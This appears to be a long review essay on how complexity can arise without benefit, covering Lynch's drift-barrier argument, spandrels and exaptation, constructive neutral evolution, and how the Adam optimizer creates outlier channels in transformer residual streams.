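In *Evolutionary layering and the limits to cellular perfection* (2012), Lynch argues from the drift barrier that a new cellular feature may raise fitness, but often only temporarily. Suppose a cell evolves a second system for correcting copying errors. Errors that the first system misses now do less damage, so selection on that system weakens, and it deteriorates until the total error rate is back near the barrier. The cell then has to build and maintain two systems to achieve what one did before. The second system is adaptive by origin, since selection favoured it when it arose, and removing it later would do harm, even though the cell is no better off than its simpler ancestor.

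### The dispute over population size and genome size

The most contested part of Lynch's argument is the comparison between species. In *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?*, Whitney and Garland (2010) objected that Lynch and Conery had treated each species as independent evidence, although related species inherit much of their biology from a common ancestor. If an early mammal had a small population and a large genome, ten of its descendants may share both traits, and counting them as ten confirmations would exaggerate the evidence. Whitney and Garland illustrate this with eight imaginary species in two groups. Across all eight, a plain correlation between two traits gives an r² of 0.62, even though the traits are negatively related within each group. The correlation comes entirely from the split between the groups, and it vanishes (r² = 0.01) when the comparison accounts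 for the family tree.

Whitney and Garland then applied this correction to 29 of the original species. A tenfold drop in Ne·u went with a genome about 15 times larger before the correction, but the estimated increase afterward was about twofold and statistically indistinguishable from none. Gene number, intron size, intron number and three other measures also showed no significant relationship with Ne·u after the correction. All the estimates were still in the direction Lynch and Conery predicted, so Whitney and Garland allowed that the data set may have been too small to detect an effect.

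Lynch (2011), in *Statistical Inference on the Mechanisms of Genome Evolution*, replied that the correction was inappropriate. The genetic variation within a species goes back only about 4Ne generations, far less than the time since humans and mice diverged, so they cannot have inherited their present diversity from their common ancestor. He also thought the family tree unreliable and the diversity estimates very noisy. His most important argument was that if complexity changes at a threshold in Ne·u, two related species on the same side of it should show no consistent difference, so a method that compares such pairs would find almost nothing even if the hypothesis were true.

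In *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited*, Whitney, Boussau and colleagues (2011) found that related species resemble each other in Ne·u nearly as much as if it had changed at random along the branches of the tree. This makes sense if Ne depends on inherited traits such as body size and mating system. They found no significant link between Ne·u and genome size in any of six analyses, which used two family trees with three sets of branch lengths each. In a more flexible type of model, four of six versions did recover the strong link, but they fitted the data less well than the two that did not. Lynch and Conery had themselves reported a straight-line relationship for genome size rather than a threshold, and for introns and mobile elements there were too few species above the threshold for any test.

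Chih-Horng Kuo and colleagues compared 42 pairs of bacterial genomes and found smaller genomes where drift was stronger, the opposite of what one would expect if weak selection always let DNA accumulate. Lynch considers this strong support for his hypothesis. He argues that drift lets a genome change in whatever direction mutation pushes it, and that deletions outnumber insertions in bacteria, while the spread of mobile elements makes eukaryotic genomes tend to grow. Whitney and colleagues replied that this was a revision of the hypothesis, and that there was little direct evidence on which kind of mutation is more common in either group. Until someone measures this, any correlation between Ne·u and genome size, positive or negative, can count as consistent with the hypothesis. This is a more serious weakness than the choice of statistical method, though more measurements could remove it.

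Much larger data sets now exist. *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size* (Marino, Debaecker and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 species of birds, mammals, ray-finned fishes, insects and molluscs. It measured long-term drift with dN/dS, the rate at which protein-changing mutations became fixed divided by the rate for silent ones. Stronger drift fixes more of the slightly harmful protein changes, so the ratio should rise as Ne falls, and as expected it was higher in species with larger bodies and longer lives. After correction for shared ancestry, mobile elements accounted for about 42% of the variation in genome size, but dN/dS predicted almost none of it. Lewin and Eyre-Walker estimated Ne more directly, using mutation rates measured in families and laboratory lines. Their estimates for 120 species range from 12,500 in the green monkey to 88.3 million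 in the single-celled *Paramecium tetraurelia*, and they had genome sizes for 63 animals and plants.

The table gives the share of variation in genome size that each measure of drift accounts for. The shares in the last two columns come from different kinds of model and are not strictly comparable, so the P-values are the better guide to the corrected results.

| Study | Measure of drift | Species | Ignoring ancestry | Allowing for ancestry |
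|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitney and Garland | Ne·u | 29 | 64% | 8% (P = 0.14) |
| Marino and colleagues | dN/dS | 785 | 28% | 0.1% (P = 0.18) |
| Lewin and Eyre-Walker | Ne | up to 63 | 53% | 2% (P = 0.28) |

Lewin and Eyre-Walker did confirm the first step of Lynch's argument. Once they separated sexual from asexual species, those with a smaller Ne had more protein-changing variation relative to silent variation, a sign of weaker selection. The next step, from weaker selection to larger genomes, remains unconfirmed.

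Lynch's threshold provides a partial defence of this view. In the 22 species for which Lewin and Eyre-Walker had two kinds of diversity estimate, average diversity was about 0.7%, which implies an Ne·u of roughly 0.002 in a diploid. If most animals are that far below the threshold of 0.015, drift is strong enough in all of them for extra DNA to persist, and differences in Ne among them should matter little. But then something other than Ne must explain nearly all of the variation in animal genome size, which ranges from 0.02 billion to 120 billion base pairs. Drift would mainly explain the contrast between microbes and larger organisms. Much of that contrast may go back to a few ancient splits, so studying more species would not add many independent cases.

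Marino and colleagues suggest that genome size may also depend on how mobile elements behave in different lineages. These elements spread in bursts, and lineages differ in how well they silence or delete them, so an element may be more hazardous in one group than in another. Salamanders have huge genomes without having unusually small populations, perhaps because the extra DNA is less dangerous to them. Drift seems to matter over short periods. Studies of fruit flies, killifishes and a family of freshwater crustaceans have linked smaller populations to larger genomes among close relatives, and Marino and colleagues suspect that the effect fades with time. Intron number may support Lynch's view better than genome size does. *Multivariate analysis of genomic variables, effective population size, and mutation rate* (2019) found some correlation between Ne·u and intron number after allowing for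 ancestry. *Structural Mutations Set an Equilibrium Noncoding Genome Fraction* (2025) instead attributes the share of non-coding DNA to structural mutations, which rearrange, add or remove whole stretches of the genome.

### Proposed laws of growing complexity

In 2025 Lynch used these ideas to criticize two proposals that physicists, chemists and geologists had published in 2023. Jerry Coyne, a biologist, quotes Lynch's paper at length in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), on his blog Why Evolution Is True. One of the proposals, assembly theory, offers a formula for judging whether a set of objects, such as molecules, is too complex to have arisen without selection. Lynch objects that its proponents confuse the processes that produce an object with the selection that later spreads or removes it, and that they leave out drift. *Assembly Theory*,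 a 2024 commentary, is more sympathetic. It notes that the theory began as a way to detect life on distant planets, and treats it as a simple model of how parts can combine. Lynch's objection applies less to the theory on that reading, but the theory also explains less about why organisms keep the features they have.

The other proposal is a "law of increasing functional information", which Lynch takes to mean that selection constantly pushes organisms towards greater complexity. He answers with cases in which complexity brought no visible improvement or was lost. Eukaryotic ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, contain about 79 proteins to the bacterial 54, and eukaryotes need around 200 further proteins to assemble them, compared with a handful in bacteria. Yet eukaryotic ribosomes are neither faster nor more accurate than bacterial ones. Parasites typically evolve simpler genomes,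 and the animal lineage has lost many of the pathways that make amino acids. Proponents of the law had cited subfunctionalisation as an example of growing function, but Lynch considers it a burden that only weak selection permits.

Coyne agrees with most of this, but not with Lynch's claim that only a few lineages have become more complex, since most multicellular organisms have. The counterexamples are enough to rule out a universal law even if Lynch is wrong about drift. Lynch concludes that "all evidence" suggests the complexity of some lineages is an "unavoidable" result of weaker selection. The mutation-rate data lend this some support, but the genome sizes of animals do not.

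## The view that constraint comes first and use comes later

Lynch attributes extra DNA to weak selection against it. Other features may exist because an organism's development makes them unavoidable, and they become useful only later, if at all. Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that biologists neglect this possibility. The title refers to Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that noses exist to carry spectacles.

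### By-products of construction

The central dome of San Marco, the cathedral in Venice, rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space beneath the dome, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels has a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man pouring water from a pitcher in the narrow part below. The spaces result from putting a dome on arches, and the artists fitted the mosaics to them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around the pictures.

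Gould and Lewontin thought that biologists often reason like this visitor. Such a biologist divides an organism into traits and explains each as the best design for some task. If a trait is not the best design, the biologist calls it a compromise with some other well-designed trait. If the adaptive explanation fails, the biologist replaces it with another one, and so never tests the assumption that the trait is an adaptation.

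One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is an experiment by David Barash, who put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were most aggressive towards the dummy and their own mates the first time. Barash interpreted this as a defence against adultery, which is less of a threat after laying. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognised the dummy by the second visit, which Barash could have tested by showing it to a male for the first time after laying. Other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and found that males never attacked their mates. They suggested that replacement females were scarcer in that species, which made both results look adaptive.

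The closest biological match to the spandrels is a diverging pattern of lines, often V-shaped, that recurs in every group of molluscs as ridges, grooves, colours and mineral structures in the shell. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that it comes from the way shells grow and that most instances do nothing. Some clams with the coloured pattern live buried in sediment, and others have an outer layer thick enough to hide it. The pattern is useful in a few species, such as a flattened clam whose shell has translucent triangles that let light through to the algae living inside it. The pattern varies much less where it appears to be useful than where it doesn't, as expected if selection removes badly shaped versions of a working form.

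The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in 1995 that San Marco's spandrels were avoidable. Builders could support a dome over a square space in several ways, and they had reason to prefer one with smooth surfaces for mosaics. He also argued that biologists discover constraints by looking for the best design. Queller (1995) called the spandrels paper a manifesto and thought that John Maynard Smith, Ernst Mayr and George Williams had already answered its arguments. Gould later said that the paper's target was the belief that selection explains everything about the form of organisms, and that he did not doubt natural selection itself. The paper had anticipated the objection that nobody holds so extreme a view, arguing that biologists accept other explanations in principle but ignore them in practice.

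Dennett's point about the dome shows that whether a feature is a by-product depends on what one holds fixed. Given the arches and the dome, something has to fill the corners, but the builders could choose its shape. To call a biological feature unavoidable, one has to know what else development could have produced, and usually nobody does. Gould and Lewontin's criticism of untested explanations still holds, but it applies equally to untested claims that a feature is a by-product.

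### Exaptation

In 1982 Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word exaptation to mean the use of a feature for something it did not arise to do. Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021) explain in *The role of purifying selection* that the term covers two histories. Selection may have shaped the feature for a different job, or it may never have favoured the feature for anything before the present use. The clam's windows would have the second history if Seilacher is right.

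Some of the genes mammals use to build the placenta originally served viruses. A retrovirus copies its genes into the DNA of the cells it infects, and if it infects the cells that produce eggs or sperm, the host's descendants can inherit those genes. Such insertions make up 8% to 10% of the human and mouse genomes, and mutations have disabled most of them. Retroviruses have an envelope protein that fuses membranes and suppresses the host's immune response. Mammals now use versions of this protein, called syncytins, to build the placenta and to help the mother's immune system tolerate the embryo. Primates, rodents, rabbits and carnivores captured their syncytin genes from viruses independently. The protein's ability to fuse membranes evolved because it helped viruses, so its use in the placenta is an exaptation. Later mutations that tuned the protein to the placenta are adaptations, so the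 gene has a mixed origin.

Chance and selection can both contribute to a change of only two amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. About 31 million years ago, a gene duplicated in an ancestor of Old World monkeys and apes. One copy later became about 13 times better at digesting RNA, which helps against some viruses, and this improvement depends on changes at two positions in the protein. When researchers made each change alone in the reconstructed ancestral protein, one reduced its activity by 46% and the other by 21%, so selection for antiviral activity could not have favoured whichever came first. Brunet and colleagues accept the explanation that the first change spread by drift and selection then favoured the second, though the experiment can't rule out an unrelated benefit from the first.

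### How neutral steps make complexity necessary

Arlin Stoltzfus, a molecular evolutionist, proposed in 1999 that molecular machines could grow in a similar way without working better. He called this constructive neutral evolution. Suppose that protein A does a job in the cell and protein B happens to stick to it. Cells are crowded, so such contacts are common, and this one makes no difference at first. But B holds A in shape, so a mutation that would otherwise have made A unstable now does no harm and can become fixed by drift. From then on A fails without B, and selection removes any mutant that loses B, although it played no part in producing this more complex arrangement.

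Further mutations usually deepen the dependence. Suppose A can work alone only if five positions in its gene have the right DNA letters, but can work with any letters there when B is attached. After one position has changed, 12 possible single-letter changes at the other four would make A more dependent on B, and only one change would undo the first. If mutation produces all four letters equally often, each position will have the right letter a quarter of the time in the long run. The cell can safely lose B only when all five are right, which is 1/1,024 of the time.

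In more familiar accounts of complex repair systems, a harmful mutation spreads first, and selection then favours something that compensates for it. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, stress that in Stoltzfus's account the compensating component is there before the mutation, so the organism avoids a period of being worse off. One of their examples comes from the mould *Neurospora*. Some of its mitochondrial introns belong to a self-splicing type, but they now need help from a protein that normally attaches an amino acid to a carrier RNA.

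Most of the proposed examples rest on comparisons between species. Yeast mitochondria, for instance, use a ribosome with 73 subunits to make 7 core proteins of the complexes that carry out respiration. The mitochondria of trypanosomes, a group of single-celled parasites, use a ribosome with 126 subunits to make 12 such proteins. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues think the extra subunits probably add nothing, since both ribosomes do the same job. But the ribosomes could differ in speed or in how cells control them. The theory also has no general mathematical form yet, so it makes few numerical predictions.

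### Experiments on reconstructed proteins

A better test is to rebuild the ancestral version and see whether the complex one works any better. In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Gregory Finnigan, Joseph Thornton and colleagues did this for a proton pump that acidifies compartments inside the cell. The pump contains a ring of proteins. Animals build the ring from two kinds, but fungi need three: Vma3, Vma11 and Vma16. The extra kind arose when a gene duplicated in an ancestor of the fungi, and the two copies became Vma3 and Vma11.

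The team inferred the ancestral sequences from those of living species, synthesised the genes and put them into yeast strains that lacked the corresponding modern genes. Yeast with a broken pump can't grow in high concentrations of calcium chloride, so growth showed whether the pump worked. The protein from before the duplication could replace either Vma3 or Vma11. Together with the ancestral Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins, so the simpler ring still worked in a modern cell.

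The team then introduced one historical mutation from the Vma3 lineage into one copy of the ancestral protein, and one from the Vma11 lineage into another. Each copy lost some of the contacts that had let it fit anywhere in the ring. Because the losses were complementary, the cell now needed both copies, which made a three-part ring necessary without any apparent new function.

The experiment shows that the ring could have become more complex without improving, but not that the original mutations were neutral. *Evolution of the Vacuolar H+-ATPase Enzyme Complex*, a thesis on the work, says only that neutral processes could have produced the third part. In *A ratchet for protein complexity*, Doolittle (2012) conceded that one can never rule out a subtle advantage, but argued that neutrality was the most justifiable default. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication*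 later found at least eight other duplications that resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11. This repetition fits the idea that the necessary mutations are common, but biologists also treat repeated evolution as a sign of selection.

In 2020 Georg Hochberg, Thornton and colleagues studied steroid hormone receptors, proteins that assemble into pairs. According to UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity*, the reconstructed ancient receptors worked the same alone as in pairs, yet the pairing has lasted 450 million years. When the team exposed the surfaces where the partners meet, the proteins became less stable and clumped together.

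Some amino acids are hydrophobic, meaning they mix with oil but not water, and a protein with too many of them on its outer surface folds badly. Selection normally removes mutations that put them there. Once two proteins pair up, the surfaces between them are hidden from water, so these mutations do no harm there. Mutation tends to add hydrophobic amino acids, so they build up on these surfaces until neither protein folds well without the other. The team also analysed hundreds of families of paired proteins and their unpaired relatives, and found that most of the hidden surfaces had become too hydrophobic to expose.

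This mechanism starts only after a pair has formed, so it doesn't explain why the proteins first came together. Hochberg noted that useful complexes also become locked in. A very hydrophobic surface is therefore evidence that a pair would be hard to separate, but it doesn't show that the pairing is useless.

The same method can also detect a benefit. Haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, has four subunits. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues cite a reconstruction of its history in which the first step, from single proteins to pairs, may have been neutral, but the next step, from pairs to groups of four, immediately made the subunits cooperate in binding oxygen.

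In 2024, Philippe Després, Christian Landry and colleagues tested how easily two copies of a gene can become necessary. They duplicated the gene for an enzyme that works as a pair of identical proteins. Hundreds of mutations disabled the enzyme when both proteins carried the same one, but two proteins with different harmful mutations could form a working pair. One harmful mutation in each copy was enough to make the cell need both. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit, 2025) extends the theory to the behaviour of whole animals but reports no experiments.

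### The role of population size

Lynch's account and constructive neutral evolution both allow complexity to grow without benefit, but they give population size different roles. Lynch's extra DNA can spread only where selection is weak, as it is in small populations, whereas a mutation in A that B fully masks is neutral, so population size does not affect how fast such mutations accumulate. Brunet and colleagues think the more reasonable explanation in large populations is that the masking came before the mutation, because then fitness never has to fall.

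The accounts also differ on what should happen if a small population becomes large. Under Lynch's account, selection becomes strong enough to favour individuals that lose a useless stretch of DNA. But if A has come to depend on B, stronger selection only makes that dependence harder to lose.

In practice the two processes overlap. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues use "neutral" for any change that spreads by drift, including a slightly harmful gene duplication, and such changes spread more easily in small populations. The fungal ring also needs two genes where one used to be enough, which gives harmful mutations a larger target. Lynch calculates this disadvantage for duplicate genes. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* adds that weak selection lets useless RNA persist for long periods, during which it may acquire an accidental activity that the cell comes to need.

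### Purifying selection and origins

Evidence that purifying selection has preserved a sequence doesn't show that the sequence arose as an adaptation, and neither does the harm caused by removing it. Vma11 is necessary in modern yeast, but the reconstructed ancestral ring worked without it.

Brunet and colleagues point out that purifying selection and positive selection, which spreads a beneficial variant, are the same process from different starting points. Suppose 99% of a population carries one variant and 1% carries a less fit alternative. The common variant may still be spreading, or the rare one may be a new mutation that selection will soon remove. The frequencies and the fitness difference are identical, so only the history can distinguish the two cases.

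Evolutionary estimates of the functional share of the human genome measure the amount of sequence that selection now maintains, which may include a good deal that selection did not build. For this reason, Brunet and colleagues object to a proposal by the philosophers Brzović and Šustar to call any trait functional if it contributes to fitness.

The spliceosome, the large machine that cuts most introns out of RNA in eukaryotes, shows why removing one part at a time can mislead us about how a system evolved. It probably evolved from self-splicing introns, and Brunet and colleagues suspect that most of its complexity arose through constructive neutral evolution. Losing one of its proteins can now harm the cell, but that doesn't mean that each protein improved the cell when it joined, or that the whole machine makes a cell with many introns fitter than an ancestor without them. The spliceosome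 also lets cells splice the same gene differently in different tissues, but this later use can't explain why the early steps occurred.

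## The view that the optimizer creates structure the loss does not ask for

An optimizer can create structure in a neural network as a by-product of how it updates the weights. Tim Dettmers found that certain channels in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other channel. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why large values gather in single channels. They call a set of axes that stands out in this way a privileged basis, and nothing in the architecture seems to require one. Several research groups have traced this pattern in the residual stream to the way Adam rescales each weight's step.

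### Why no channel should be special

A layer reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes its output back through another matrix. Suppose the stream has only two channels and holds the vector (2, 1). A layer that reads it with weights (1, 1) gets 2 + 1 = 3. Now rotate the stream with the rule

(a, b) → (0.8a − 0.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b).

The vector becomes (1, 2). Applying the same rule to the weights gives (0.2, 1.4), and the layer still gets 0.2 × 1 + 1.4 × 2 = 3. Rotating the weights that write to the stream as well changes the numbers in the network's channels but not the function it computes. Feed-forward layers do treat each of their neurons separately, but only after one matrix reads the stream and before another writes to it.

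Normalisation preserves the rotation symmetry if it uses one learned factor for the whole vector, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. According to *ARO* (2026), the symmetry is then exact for the whole transformer. A separate learned factor for each channel, as in the LLaMA models, breaks it slightly. Reordering the channels or flipping their signs still leaves the function unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match, and *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) gives the rules for doing so.

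Van Nierop (2024) explains in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* that a continuous family of weight settings therefore gives the same function. Every member has the same loss, so rotating the residual stream moves the network along a flat direction. The weight decay penalty also stays the same, because a rotation leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged. So if trained networks consistently have large values in single channels, something other than the loss must have picked out the axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that this freedom also explains much of the difference between separately trained copies of a model, hypothesizing that the copies compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream. Its evidence comes from small models, the largest being Pythia-70m.

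### Kurtosis as a measure

Elhage and colleagues needed a way to detect a privileged basis without choosing a threshold for what counts as a large value. They used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by its extremes. For the values *x* that a token has across all the channels, with mean μ,

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)².

A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Some researchers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

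If the network has no preferred axes, each feature it represents points in a random direction. One can generate a random direction in a space with many dimensions by drawing every coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescaling the result, so each feature contributes normally distributed values to the channels. The stream is a sum of such features, and a sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so its kurtosis should be about 3.

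A single outlier channel can greatly increase kurtosis. If 1,279 channels hold values drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and one channel holds 20, the kurtosis is about 74. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows that when one channel dominates, kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of channels, so a wide model can score higher than a narrow one with the same kind of outlier.

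A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because features aligned with the axes could themselves have normally distributed values. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely, since they expect most features to be inactive most of the time.

### The rotation experiments

Elhage and colleagues trained a transformer with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels, and counted any activation larger than 6 in absolute value as an outlier. Over a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 channels, and the kurtosis was far above 3. When they applied a random rotation to the same activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the large values were tied to the axes in which the network had trained.

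LayerNorm, the standard normalisation in their model, was an obvious possible cause of the outliers. It subtracts the mean across channels and multiplies each channel by its own learned factor, and both operations depend on the axes. The team replaced it with a version that has a single learned factor and does not subtract the mean. The new model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

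Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a very small number to a very large one loses digits, so a network might do better if it kept large and small features in separate channels. To test this, the team rotated the stream of a finished model and adjusted its weights to match. This raised the loss, about 3.02, by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting weights.

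Precision might still matter during training, when gradients also vary greatly in size. The team therefore trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the residual stream and reversed it when it wrote. All the layers therefore computed in one set of axes, while the stream carried information in another. In the independent-rotations model, each read and write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared axes.

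Both models trained essentially as well as the ordinary one. Their loss curves differed slightly at the start and converged within about a billion tokens. The kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. The shared-rotation model still had tails as heavy as the original's in the axes its layers computed in. The independent-rotations model had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. The outliers evidently come from what happens inside the layers, and they become large only when many layers share the same axes.

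These counterfactual retraining experiments show that good performance doesn't require the alignment, since a network without a privileged basis in its residual stream reaches the same loss. They are weaker evidence about what causes the alignment. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam because it was the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes, but they had not trained a model without it. They called their conclusion provisional and allowed that some unidentified mechanism might contribute.

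### Why Adam depends on the axes

The rotation rule above also shows how SGD and Adam differ. Suppose two weights have a steady gradient of (2, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01. SGD changes the weights by −(0.02, 0.01). In the rotated axes, the gradient is (1, 2) and SGD changes the weights by −(0.01, 0.02). Rotating this change back gives −(0.02, 0.01), so the choice of axes does not affect SGD's step.

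Adam moves every weight with a steady gradient by the same amount, so it changes the weights by −(0.01, 0.01). It takes the same step in the rotated axes, but rotating that step back gives −(0.014, 0.002). Adam therefore moves in two quite different directions from the same starting point on the same loss, depending on the axes used to describe the weights. Kaul and colleagues prove the general result, which holds because squaring the coordinates of a rotated gradient is not the same as rotating the squares.

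This explains how Adam can single out the axes, but not why a few channels grow so large. Kaul and colleagues suggest that some channels happen to have small gradients early in training, when Adam's averages are still unreliable. Dividing by a small number produces large steps, so the weights that write to those channels grow. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, they found that the channels with unusually large output weights in the feed-forward layers also had unusually small squared gradients. This correlation fits their explanation, but large weights might also make the gradients small, so it does not show which came first.

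### Training without Adam

The obvious test is to train with SGD instead of Adam. *S2D* (2026), which treats extreme activations as preventable artefacts of Adam, cites an earlier experiment that compared the two on a 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of computer-generated children's stories. The model's excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients without rescaling them. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The extra steps gave outliers more time to form, which makes their absence more convincing.

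Adam and SGD differ in more than their dependence on axes, so Kaul and colleagues also built OrthoAdam, an optimizer that differs from Adam only in the axes it depends on. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's two running averages and its step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back before applying it. Each set of weights has its own rotation, and the network is unchanged.

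They compared the optimizers on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters, training the SGD versions eight times longer than the others. Most of the models used a modified softmax that lets a head attend to nothing.

| Optimizer | Learned factors in normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one | modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
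| SGD with momentum | one | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one | ordinary | 323 | 27.3 |
| Adam | one per channel | modified | 230 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | one per channel | modified | 381 | 26.7 |

RMSProp keeps Adam's running average of squared gradients but not its average of the gradients themselves, so the high kurtosis it produces suggests that the rescaling is a cause. Comparing Adam with OrthoAdam in the same network gives stronger evidence. Moving the averages into random axes reduced the kurtosis from 140 to 3 and barely changed the perplexity.

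The last three rows of the table complicate this explanation. When normalisation had a factor for each channel, OrthoAdam's kurtosis was higher than Adam's. Elhage and colleagues removed those factors but kept Adam, and their outliers also survived. Adam and the per-channel factors both depend on the axes, and it seems that either can be enough to produce outliers. The result with the ordinary softmax is harder to explain, because softmax acts on attention scores, which do not depend on the stream's axes. Something else must line large values up with a channel in that model, and the experiment does not identify it.

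In a longer run of the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam cut the kurtosis from about 142 to 20 at tokens after the first, but only from 515 to 446 at the first token. Adam's rescaling thus accounts for most of the outliers at later tokens, but for few of the extreme ones at the first token, where massive activations usually appear. In a LLaMA-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone made no difference at any position, and it removed the outliers only when combined with the modified softmax. *S2D*'s conclusion that earlier work has established extreme magnitudes as artefacts of the optimizer is therefore too strong.

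### What Adam gains from the standard axes

If the axes are arbitrary, rotating them should not hurt Adam's performance, as it didn't in the models of Elhage and colleagues. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that it sometimes hurts a lot. Like OrthoAdam, their method rotates the gradients, lets Adam compute a step, and rotates the step back. Randomly rotating all the weights at once slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and of an image-classifying transformer by 96%. It hardly affected ResNet-50, an older type of image classifier.

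The damage depended on which weights the rotation mixed. Mixing only weights leading into the same neuron did no harm and slightly improved GPT-2. Mixing weights leading out of the same neuron slowed training, and mixing all the weights in a layer slowed it more. After a global rotation, Adam's averages of squared gradients were more alike across the weights, so its step sizes varied less. A reasonable interpretation is that Adam benefits from giving different parts of a network different step sizes, and a global rotation mixes those parts together.

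Rotating the residual stream is a much milder change. In a matrix that reads from the stream, the rotation mixes only weights that feed the same neuron, which is harmless. In a matrix that writes to the stream, it mixes weights that leave the same neuron, which slowed training in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. Elhage and colleagues saw no such slowdown, so the results do not fully agree, but neither set is evidence that the outlier channels speed up training.

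Zhang and colleagues also found axes in which Adam trained GPT-2 faster than in the standard ones. They chose rotations from the gradients using singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix G as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, or G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the amounts of stretch. They recomputed the rotations every 250 steps.

### Muon and larger models

Muon, a newer optimizer, uses the same decomposition. It replaces a gradient matrix G with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the two rotations and makes all the stretches equal. Rotating the residual stream by R changes the gradient of a matrix that writes to it from G to RG, and Muon's step rotates in the same way, from UVᵀ to RUVᵀ. Muon therefore favors none of the stream's axes, but it does favor some weight matrices over others. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports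 that Muon produces weight matrices with nearly equal stretches, while Adam produces matrices with uneven ones.

If Adam's rescaling were the only cause of the outliers, switching to Muon should remove them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, using a LLaMA-style model with 1.4 billion parameters. They wanted to save memory by storing a model's numbers in only 4 bits, but a single huge value stretches the scale so far that ordinary values are rounded away.

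After 100 billion tokens, the excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam. It was 1,575 with Muon for most of the network and Adam for the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector, and 361 with Muon for the embeddings as well. The team eliminated the outliers while keeping Adam on the embeddings. They gave normalisation a single learned factor and added a trainable matrix that mixes the channels of each embedding before the other layers process it. With only one of these changes the excess kurtosis was 67, with only the other it was 703, and with both it was 0.04.

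Park and colleagues infer that outliers spread through the network once they form anywhere in it, which would explain why using Adam on the embeddings alone is enough to keep them. The model without outliers performed as well as the others at ordinary precision, averaging 41.4 on ten benchmarks against 41.5 for Adam. The team then trained it on a trillion tokens, and the outliers did not return. In 4-bit form it scored 35.7, compared with 26.5 for an equivalent model trained with Adam. This is the best evidence that outlier channels are unnecessary at a realistic scale, although 1.4 billion parameters is small for a current language model, and it is hard to say how much Adam contributes because the team made three changes at once.

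Changing the optimizer late in training has little effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Adam and Muon in distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two, and about equal on the other two. The runs appear to have slightly adjusted models that were already trained, so they are weak evidence about how outliers first form.

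### Large features and privilege that depends on content

A kurtosis of 3 means that no channel stands out, but the network may still contain a very large feature. If a rotation spread a value of 400 in one channel evenly across all 2,048 channels, each would have a magnitude of about 9. The rotation experiments therefore explain why large features line up with single channels, but not why the network has them.

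Some of those features may be useful. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that outlier dimensions help language models by favouring frequent tokens. This bias could help because common words are good guesses when the text gives few clues. The optimizer could still have a role, since the loss could favour the bias while Adam determined which channels carry it. The channels' usefulness would not show that they arose for this purpose, because a network could have come to use channels that were already large.

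Guda has proposed a different kind of privilege, one that follows from what the model is predicting. A transformer compares its final residual vector with one vector for each token in the vocabulary and predicts the token with the highest score. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), Guda's study of models from six families, uses the predicted token's vector as a reference direction. It removes that direction from the stream and sorts the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them between prompts.

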